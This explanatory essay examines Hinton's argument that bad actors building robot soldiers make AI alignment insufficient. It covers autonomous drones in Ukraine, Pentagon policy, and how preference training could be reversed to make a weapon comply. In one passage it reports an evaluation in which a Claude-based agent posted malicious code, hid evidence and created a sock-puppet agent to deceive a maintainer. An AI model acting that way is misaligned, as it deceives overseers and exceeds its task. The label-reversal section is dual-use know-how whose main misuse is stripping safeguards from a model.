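# Can AI be aligned while some actors deliberately build harmful systems such as robot soldiers?

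## Hinton's argument and what "aligned" means in it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Much of the research assumes that the developer means well, and asks how the system might still do something the developer didn't want. In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew attention to developers who do not mean well. His research on neural networks, programs that learn from data through webs of simulated neurons, underlies today's AI and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

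On 3 May, Hinton spoke by video to EmTech Digital, a conference that MIT Technology Review held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said people need a way to make sure that machines smarter than themselves will still do things that benefit people, and that they have to find it in a world with "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying of this task, "it seems very hard to me." Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes a bleaker line from the same talk: "I'm not sure there is a solution."

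Two days earlier, the New York Times had published an interview in which Hinton explained why he was leaving Google, where he had been a vice president. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports that he also opposed "robot soldiers" in the interview. Robot soldiers can be drones or unmanned ground vehicles as well as humanoid machines, provided they are lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, such weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision.

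Hinton told Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he had always planned to retire at 75, his age when he resigned, but he timed his departure so that he could speak freely. The resignation was less of a protest than many headlines suggested. He also did not want AI research to stop. More than 27,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Hinton had not, and in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) he called the request "completely unrealistic" because AI was too useful in fields such as medicine and flood forecasting. At EmTech he also cited competition, saying that Google would not stop while Microsoft advanced, and that the United States and China would not stop either. He thought that stopping might be rational but that it was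 naive to expect it.

Hinton's position has since changed. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want development slowed soon. But the worry about bad actors applies as long as development continues, even slowly.

### The argument in steps

Hinton made the remark in passing. Read beside the other interviews he gave that week, it amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

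1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. People must then have a way of making those systems act for people's benefit.
3. Some actors want AI that kills.
4. Nobody can rely on those actors to build in protective measures, or to keep the measures that others have built in.
5. So solving the technical problem for careful developers may not make the world safe.

Hinton argues that AI will overtake people partly because he thinks chatbots have a better way of learning than the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the chatbots of 2023 had about one trillion, yet the chatbots stored thousands of times more general facts than any person knows. This inference is weak, since a chatbot is also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. His other reason is stronger. Ten thousand copies of one system can each train on different data and then pool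 what they have learned by copying numbers to one another, at what he estimates is trillions of bits a second. People share only a few hundred bits a second through sentences.

In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is closer than he ever believed. This makes Aidan Gomez's 2023 complaint less convincing now. Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. But Hinton's argument depends less on superintelligence being close than it first appears, because a robot soldier can kill a great many people while being much less intelligent than they are. Superior intelligence raises the stakes and makes the need for benevolence pressing, because people could no longer count on overpowering or outwitting a machine that turned on them.

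Hinton argues that intelligence alone does not make a machine benevolent. In November 2026 he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things". According to Quanta Magazine, a version of this point was one of the two foundations of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

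In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI concludes that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one works out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Intelligence therefore helps a machine understand what people meant, but whether it cares is a separate question. Hinton thinks present systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they have been given. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub. The tiger will be able to kill its owner once it is grown, so the owner's safety depends on its not wanting to.

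Hinton gave names to support his claim that some actors want AI that kills. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), he says Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to make "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians". Business Insider reported that in the same conversation he named both Putin and Ron DeSantis, then governor of Florida, as bad actors who might use AI for "winning wars or manipulating electorates", but a category that includes both men is too broad to support an argument.

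A weapon builder is any state, company or group that makes robot soldiers, for good reasons or bad. A malicious developer builds or adapts AI to harm others wrongfully. Ukraine's drone makers belong to the first group, and building drones to resist an invasion does not put them in the second. Hinton said in June 2026, with Ukraine in mind, that military AI was "more complicated than I used to think" (Çıtak, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*).

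Hinton stated the premise about protective measures most clearly on American public television, two days after the EmTech talk. Asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he said it was the combination. He told Bennett and Cuevas, in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, which do not necessarily want "be nice to people" as the first rule. Some, he said, would prefer a rule to "kill people of a particular kind".

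### Models, weights and fine-tuning

Hinton's phrase "first rule" was shorthand. Modern AI systems contain no such rule for anyone to install or lock, because of how developers make them.

A model is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a very large calculation that takes in text, images or sensor readings and produces a sentence, a label or a command to a motor. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the next. Training usually starts with random weights, so the first outputs are nonsense. A program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the gap. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can do something useful, although nobody has written down how it does it.

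Hinton told One Decision that people's control over such a system is like their control over a child. A programmer can change ordinary software by editing a few lines of code, but no lines specify a neural network's behaviour, so a developer has to train it to behave differently. A rule such as "be nice to people" is at best a tendency spread across the network's weights.

More training can strengthen or weaken that tendency. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it costs a small fraction of what making the model did. Chatbots are usually made polite and helpful through a kind of fine-tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training shifts the weights towards answers that earn high ratings, whatever the raters prefer.

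The weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which the developer can monitor or refuse. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. These are called open-weight models, and their developers can no longer control how people use the copies they download.

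Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering dangerous material out of its training data or monitoring its use. A malicious developer who trains a model from scratch can leave them out. One who obtains someone else's weights can try to train the refusals away and has no reason to monitor the model's use. Hinton told the New York Times that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

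Hinton's premise needs one qualification, because even a ruthless builder wants a weapon that spares his own side and stops when told. But nobody can count on him to keep the safety measures that protect other people.

### Aligned with whom?

Brown's article explains alignment as ensuring "that AI is doing what humans want it to do". Hinton, in the quotation that follows, speaks of machines doing what is "beneficial for us". These descriptions differ for robot soldiers, despite sounding similar, because a robot soldier can do what the people who deploy it want while harming others.

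Suppose an army fields a robot soldier that carries out every order exactly as its commander means it. The commander tells it to kill everyone in a captured village. It does so, avoids the commander's own troops, and stops when the last villager is dead. An engineer who examined the machine afterwards would find no fault, because it understood the order and added no aim of its own.

The machine has intent alignment because it tries to do what the people it serves want, whatever that is. It lacks value alignment, which would mean acting on values that take account of everyone it affects, including people its operator wants to harm. A value-aligned machine would have refused, and the commander would have considered it defective. The massacre is misuse, meaning harm that an AI system does because a person wanted it done. If the machine had instead attacked a different village that nobody wanted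 it to attack, it would have lacked both kinds of alignment, and its builders would have had an ordinary alignment problem to fix.

The outcome in the example also depends on the alignment target, the person or group whose goals a builder makes the system serve. Here that was whoever held the controls. Most armies forbid massacres, so a machine that served the high command and its standing orders would have refused this commander and still been intent-aligned. That would protect the villagers only as long as the high command wanted no massacre. *Types and degrees of alignment* lists many possible targets, from a single user to all of humanity, and argues that a builder must pick one as primary because a machine cannot serve two masters. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, similarly separates the technical question of how to encode values from the normative question of which values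 to encode. Answering the technical question would not by itself protect the villagers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the building of superintelligence, think this discussion is premature. In "Aligned to whom?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they call the question moot because nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI. They argue that a dictator who built a superintelligence would have no more control over it than anyone else, and would die with the rest. They may well be right about superintelligence, but their objection is much weaker for a weapon of ordinary ability, which could carry out a massacre even if it followed orders only most of the time. The objection would also stop applying once someone solved the technical problem, and Hinton's remark is about what happens after that.

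### Harder, or insufficient

The statement "It seems very hard to me" combines two claims. The first is that malicious developers make alignment technically harder. The second is that even a complete technical solution would leave people in danger from those developers.

The first claim is the weaker one. A killer robot in one country does not change the mathematics of training a helpful model in another. Hostile actors can make alignment harder indirectly, by rushing careful developers or by forcing them to design safeguards that withstand deliberate tampering as well as accidents. These problems are real, but more money, time and talent can address them.

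The second claim doesn't depend on alignment being technically difficult. If a perfect alignment method became available tomorrow, free for anyone to use, the commander would still want the village destroyed, and he would have a better tool for destroying it.

The two problems are separate, because the technical problem would remain even if there were no malicious developers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, described an example at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, Field reports, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. Nobody had asked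 it to do any of this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that two months before the lectures, Christiano had seen "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Misuse does not require superintelligence. In the week of Hinton's talk, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticized him for skipping over harms that were already happening, including hate speech and nonconsensual pornography. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said at the time that his main concern was people exploiting AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. Hinton himself told Zhao that the risks from bad actors are more urgent than the risk of AI taking control. He stresses the risk of AI taking control because fewer people had taken it seriously.

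The two claims imply different remedies. In 2023 Hinton estimated that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI and 1 per cent into studying its dangers, and he asked for a more even split. Research on that scale might solve a hard technical problem, but it would do little to restrain a commander who already has a machine that obeys him.

Cooperation against threats such as robot soldiers is also harder to achieve, because a government that wants them does not regard them as a shared danger. Hinton expects rival states to work together against an AI takeover, since none of them wants one, but he told Amanpour and Company that for the other threats it is "more difficult to see" where collaboration would come from.

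How much of the conclusion survives therefore depends on questions that the premises do not settle:

- What can robot soldiers do now, and who builds them?
- Do alignment methods serve whoever controls the training, whatever that person wants?
- How does a malicious developer get a capable model, and how long does it take?
- Does a machine built to kill stay under its builder's control, or might it form subgoals, such as gaining power, that the builder never chose?
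- How far does competition reduce what developers spend on safety?
- When a developer refuses to supply weapons, does that prevent anything, or does a rival take the contract?
- Can aligned systems hold off hostile ones, as Hinton hopes when he proposes that the best-resourced developers build benevolent AIs to keep malicious ones under control?
- Can states agree on limits to weapons that some of them want?

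## What robot soldiers can do now and who builds them

The robot soldiers that have reached a battlefield so far are mostly small drones, each carrying a camera, a computer and an explosive charge. An attack by one of them has four steps:

1. The drone senses its surroundings, usually through a camera that produces a stream of images.
2. Software recognises objects in the images. A neural network trained on labelled pictures marks each thing it finds, gives it a label such as "truck" or "person", and attaches a score for how good the match is.
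3. A person or the software chooses a target. For software, the rule can be as simple as attacking the highest-scoring truck or person inside a given area.
4. The drone strikes. Software can keep the target in the centre of the picture and steer towards it until the charge goes off.

People worry most about how the drone chooses targets, and this may be the crudest part of the software because it uses a numerical score instead of judgement. If the builder sets a low minimum score for attacking, the drone will miss fewer soldiers but hit more tractors. The label "person" also doesn't distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering, or from a farmer.

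The US military classifies these weapons by what the human operator does, however sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories, which divide the work roughly like this:

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Person | Person | Person |
| Sensing and recognising | Machine, often with a person watching | Machine | Machine |
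| Choosing the target | Person | Machine, but a person can stop it | Machine |
| Striking | Person or machine | Machine, but a person can stop it | Machine |

Only the weapons in the right-hand column are lethal autonomous weapons. A missile that guides itself to a target picked by a person belongs in the left-hand column, however much computing it does. A commander who uses a lethal autonomous weapon still decides to launch it and where to send it, and so chooses to kill people, but doesn't select the individuals.

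Human supervision, the middle column, may be weaker than it looks. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that under realistic conditions supervisors end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions, partly because machines act faster than people can think and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. A weapon can also change category without looking any different. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a software update can greatly expand what an existing weapon does, while military rules are still written as if a weapon stays as the army bought it.

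### Why jamming takes the choice away from people

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. As the drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammer, the pilot's signal weakens and the noise grows. The pilot therefore tends to lose the picture near the end of the flight, when aim matters most.

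Builders can work around this and still let a person choose the target. The pilot marks a truck while the video is clear, and the drone follows it without further help. But if the jamming begins before the pilot sees a target, the drone must either give up or find one itself. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, but the cable limits how far they can fly.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. The Congressional Research Service also mentions, as an advantage of autonomous weapons, that they could operate where communications fail. Jamming, though purely defensive, therefore gives the attacker a reason to let weapons choose targets without a person.

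### The evidence from Ukraine

The clearest reported case of drones killing soldiers without human oversight became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that a Ukrainian military unit had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the interview, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video.

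Since nobody could watch the attack, the unit sent piloted drones over the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian report, the scene looked much like the aftermath of ordinary Ukrainian drone strikes, so the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had done the killing. But ordinary drones were killing soldiers on that front all the time, so this conclusion is only as reliable as the unit's knowledge of what was there before the attack.

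Kokhanovskyy, who says the test happened, has good access but also makes drones for a living. He supplied technology for the test but did not attend it, and the drones were not Aero Center's. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. The date is also uncertain, because Lrytas places the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which fits 2023 better than the mid-2024 date in Small Wars Journal. The account is probably true, because little of the technology is exotic, but nobody has established it.

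Older claims are even weaker. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, might have attacked people on its own in 2020. Reports in 2023 described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking targets on their own, but the targets were vehicles such as tanks, and no one confirmed any deaths.

The Russian case is more recent and has better evidence, since it rests on wreckage rather than a second-hand recollection. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. The Ukrainian military examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. Its investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.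 *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the drone ran on a minicomputer made by the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but it is available there through resale markets. The computer is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did, and the investigators belong to one side of the war.

AI helps Ukraine's drones find routes and recognise objects, but representatives of the defence industry and the ministry told reporters that Ukraine forbids it from making the final decision to attack, because human operators greatly reduce the risk of killing Ukraine's own troops or civilians. In March 2025, an expert quoted in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* described the human in the loop as "more like a safety measure" because recognition software had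 made mistakes. The same expert said that Ukraine had no law on the matter and would not stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons. The prohibition may therefore be easy to lift, and Kokhanovskyy says that officials are already discussing with companies whether to relax it.

### Humanoid soldiers are much further off

Hinton's phrase suggests a machine with arms and legs, and Foundation, a start-up in San Francisco, is building one. In February 2026 it sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for a logistics trial. The company also envisions using them for scouting, recovering casualties, inspecting hazards and eventually combat. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, argues that a robot shaped like a person can use the tools and weapons people already have. He also says humans must always control decisions to use lethal force, so an armed Phantom built to his description would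 not be a lethal autonomous weapon.

The current model could not fire that gun. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), drawing on the BBC, reports that the MK-1 has no battery, is not weatherproof, cannot get up after a fall and lacks the hand strength to shoot. Foundation is developing a successor meant to run for six hours and have wrists that can handle firearms. It wants to make 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 for under $20,000 each. The company says in Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) that humanoids may become weapons by 2027.

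Those targets deserve little weight. Forty thousand robots at that price would cost up to $800 million a year, while Foundation reportedly holds $24 million in US military research contracts. Dean Fankhauser of the robotics advisory firm Robozaps told the BBC that today's humanoids struggle with basic warehouse tasks. Robert Griffin of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition said soldiers have already outwitted AI systems by behaving unpredictably. A flying drone avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need to climb stairs and only has to work once.

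### Governments are reconsidering the human role

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. None of this is a decision, but the official's reasoning would make Britain's standard depend on that of its least careful enemy.

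US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, has governed these weapons since 25 January 2023. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. Human judgement in this sense requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. On that reading, an officer who sent ten Terminator drones to a chosen section of the front might have exercised enough judgement.

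The directive's other requirements would be harder for such drones to meet. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. The military must test it again after any change in how it operates, for instance through machine learning. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

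These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public version. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the requirement harder to undo than it is in a directive, though still just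 as vague.

The Pentagon wants more of these machines. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create the command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass it.

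Despite the command's name, its mission is not limited to autonomous weapons. The memo refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which covers remotely piloted drones as well as drones that select their own targets. The US Army's plans are more specific. It wants to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" (artillery, missiles and similar weapons) so that troops have them by the 2028 fiscal year. A self-driving vehicle may still need a person to choose its target, so these plans do not show that the United States has decided to field lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have said only that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

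### Builders who say they are defending themselves

Few of these builders clearly fit the phrase "bad actors." Ukraine is resisting an invasion, British and American officials point to their rivals, and Foundation says its robots would keep soldiers out of deadly places and might spare civilians whom an air strike would kill. Such statements don't settle much, since Russia also describes its war as defensive. Malicious developers differ from other weapon builders in the wrongful harm they do, and the evidence for that is what they attack and why. The drone's design is little evidence either way, because the same model running the same software could be used to defend a trench one week and hunt civilians the next.

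Hinton has changed his mind about lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2023 he called on governments, in an interview with the American programme 60 Minutes, to commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023). In an NBC News interview published on 9 June 2026, he said he used to think people should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, but that when he considers Ukraine "it becomes much more complicated". The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”* includes this wording, and the many other reports of his change of mind go back to the same interview. "Ukraine is surviving because of drones," he said, and TechBriefly (2026) reports that he stressed how hard it is to argue against using them in modern war.

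That argument is good for drones but weaker for lethal autonomous weapons. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But Ukraine officially keeps a person in the decision to attack, and Kokhanovskyy describes the Terminator test as an experiment that Ukraine never took further. If so, Ukraine has survived mostly with weapons that Hinton's original ban would have allowed. The argument would be much stronger if jamming made piloted drones useless, because a ban would then deprive Ukraine of a defence it could not replace.

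Hinton worries that autonomous weapons would make powerful countries more likely to invade weaker ones, even if the weapons worked as intended. Soldiers' deaths can turn the invading country's public against a war. Losing robots instead would cost the country money, so he fears that invading would be politically easier.

Supporters of these weapons can answer that robots make defence cheaper too. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, calls autonomous systems the new nuclear weapons and says they will protect the countries that have them. The comparison is shaky because nuclear weapons deter by being rare and catastrophic to use, whereas drones are cheap and both armies in Ukraine use them every day. Fedorov may be right that a small country with many drones is harder to conquer, but that would not stop a large country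 with many more from trying, particularly if few of its own citizens would die.

The June statement therefore changes the 2023 argument less than it might seem to. It undermines the idea that the people who build robot soldiers are a villainous minority whom everyone else could oppose together. But it strengthens the premise that some actors want AI that kills, because respectable governments are now among them. It also strengthens the conclusion that careful work on alignment may not be enough, since an army defending its country has an excellent reason to want a machine that kills on command. It weakens the remedy most, because a government will find it much harder to tell a country under attack to give up a weapon that works than to refuse to help an aggressor.

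### Whether careful states produce the same effects

Unlike malicious states, careful ones do not send drones to kill civilians as a matter of policy. They also test their weapons, and some publish embarrassing findings about how well they do so. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automatic targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That could be true of some weapons, but a drone that attacks "everything" in an area is a poor example of them.

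The Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI less consistently than its policy suggests. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss, since the division that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026)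 adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

Other effects do not depend on the builder's motives. Once one army shows that a weapon without a human in the loop works, its rivals have a reason to copy it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Mako similarly suggests that states may start adapting to reports of autonomous killing before anyone has confirmed them, so even an unverified Ukrainian test can make the next one happen sooner.

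These drones weaken accountability in the same way, whoever launches them. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. A drone with no radio link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes a breach hard to prove and easy to deny. Even when describing a successful mission, Kokhanovskyy could not say exactly what the ten drones had attacked.

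Careful states therefore add to the arms race and weaken accountability much as malicious developers do, though they are far less likely to use the weapons for massacres. That difference could disappear under a later government, which would inherit the robot soldiers and could drop the strict rules they were built under.

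## How alignment methods serve whoever controls the training

A government that inherits robot soldiers can retrain them with the same methods that made them restrained. Those methods start from somebody's judgement of which behaviour is better, and no step tests whether that judgement is decent.

### Learning from preferences

Chatbots get most of their manners from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

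1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of these choices.
2. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices people made.
3. The original model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

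A formula links the scores in step 2 to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1.

Suppose the robot soldier in the village example takes its orders in ordinary language. In answer A it refuses to kill the villagers, and in answer B it complies. Of 100 raters, 90 prefer A. For the formula to give 0.9, exp(r(B) − r(A)) must equal one ninth, so A's score must be about 2.2 higher than B's. For example, A could score +1.1 and B −1.1.

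Suppose the robot refuses half the time before step 3. Training makes refusals more common, but developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting far from the original model, because training too hard for a high score can produce strange answers that happen to score well. Ideally, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.5, this is exp(4.4), or about 81. The even odds become about 81 to 1, so the robot refuses about 99 times in 100.

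Now let the commander choose the raters, so that 90 of the 100 prefer B:

| | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer refusal | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Score for refusing | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Score for complying | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Robot refuses after training | About 99 times in 100 | About 1 time in 100 |

Reversing the preference labels requires no code changes, and the training costs the same. The reversal works for any set of comparisons because P(B preferred to A) is always 1 minus P(A preferred to B). If a set of scores fits the original labels, the same scores with their signs flipped fit the reversed labels equally well.

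Real networks are less symmetrical than the formula, because a model already has tendencies from the text it was trained on, and some may be easier to strengthen than others. A weapon builder needs to reverse only the labels about harm, because raters also reward accuracy and understanding, and reversing those labels too would make the weapon useless.

A malicious developer may not have to teach a model cruelty, because rewarding it only for doing as it is told may be enough to make it more harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, compared models trained on human ratings of helpfulness alone with models trained on ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models' harmfulness was scored from 0 to 4 on 64 hand-picked prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The models trained on helpfulness alone grew more harmful as training went on, probably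 because they became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, while the others grew less harmful. The scores are rough, since they came from a model that imitated human graders with differing standards.

Some attack drones recognise targets automatically, using software trained on labelled pictures instead of preferences. Builders have even more direct control over this software, because they decide what counts as a target.

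### Written principles instead of raters

Reversing tens of thousands of labels takes a workforce willing to do it. Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI, which removes most of that need. A model does the judging that people did before, using a short list of written principles called the "constitution".

The developer starts with a model trained only to be helpful and gives it harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model usually complies. The developer then draws a principle at random from the list and has the same model criticise its answer under that principle, for instance by identifying anything dangerous or illegal. The model then rewrites the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.

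In the next stage, preference learning, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains the reward model on these picks instead of human choices about harm. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles to produce 182,831 comparisons about harm, and added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback.

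The labels for harm come from 16 short principles, which somebody who wanted the opposite labels could rewrite in an afternoon. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warned in 2022 that "these methods also make it easier to train pernicious systems". It said the critique-and-rewrite stage might be particularly accessible, because it doesn't require an efficient setup for reinforcement learning. It also warned that developers who needed less human feedback could more easily release systems that few people had observed. A malicious developer would probably welcome needing fewer human raters, since raters can quit or talk to journalists.

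The training recipe starts with a model that follows harmful requests, so anyone able to use the recipe already has a model suited to judging by a cruel principle. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might refuse to apply such a principle.

### Takeover or tyranny

If these methods work equally well for anyone, better methods might make the world safer in one way and more dangerous in another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking. Misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal, but aligned AGI, by which they mean roughly intent-aligned AGI, might give the same power to a tyrant.

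The philosopher Simon Friederich warned in 2023 that aligned AGI could lead to tyranny. He argued that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". A few people with a near-monopoly on such a system could have far more power than any present technology gives. They could hardly use a misaligned system this way, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a machine that pursues other goals.

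Friederich's argument depends on whom the system is aligned to serve. If it serves a particular group, any member might use it for their own benefit, and it gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside the group. A larger group leaves fewer people outside, and if the group includes everyone with a moral claim, the system may not ignore anyone's interests. So the danger does not follow from the definition of alignment alone.

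Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a tyrant's plans. Another might follow orders well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still try to take over later.

It also matters whether a system's goals change when the goals of the person or group it is aligned with change. Suppose a general trains robots in January to guard the border, which is all he wants, but decides in June to overthrow the government. Robots with static alignment would keep his January goals and stay at the border, while robots with dynamic alignment would adopt his new goals and march on the capital. Static alignment would frustrate this general, but also a decent one who wanted to correct a mistake in his January orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment present methods produce. Training a model to follow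 arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

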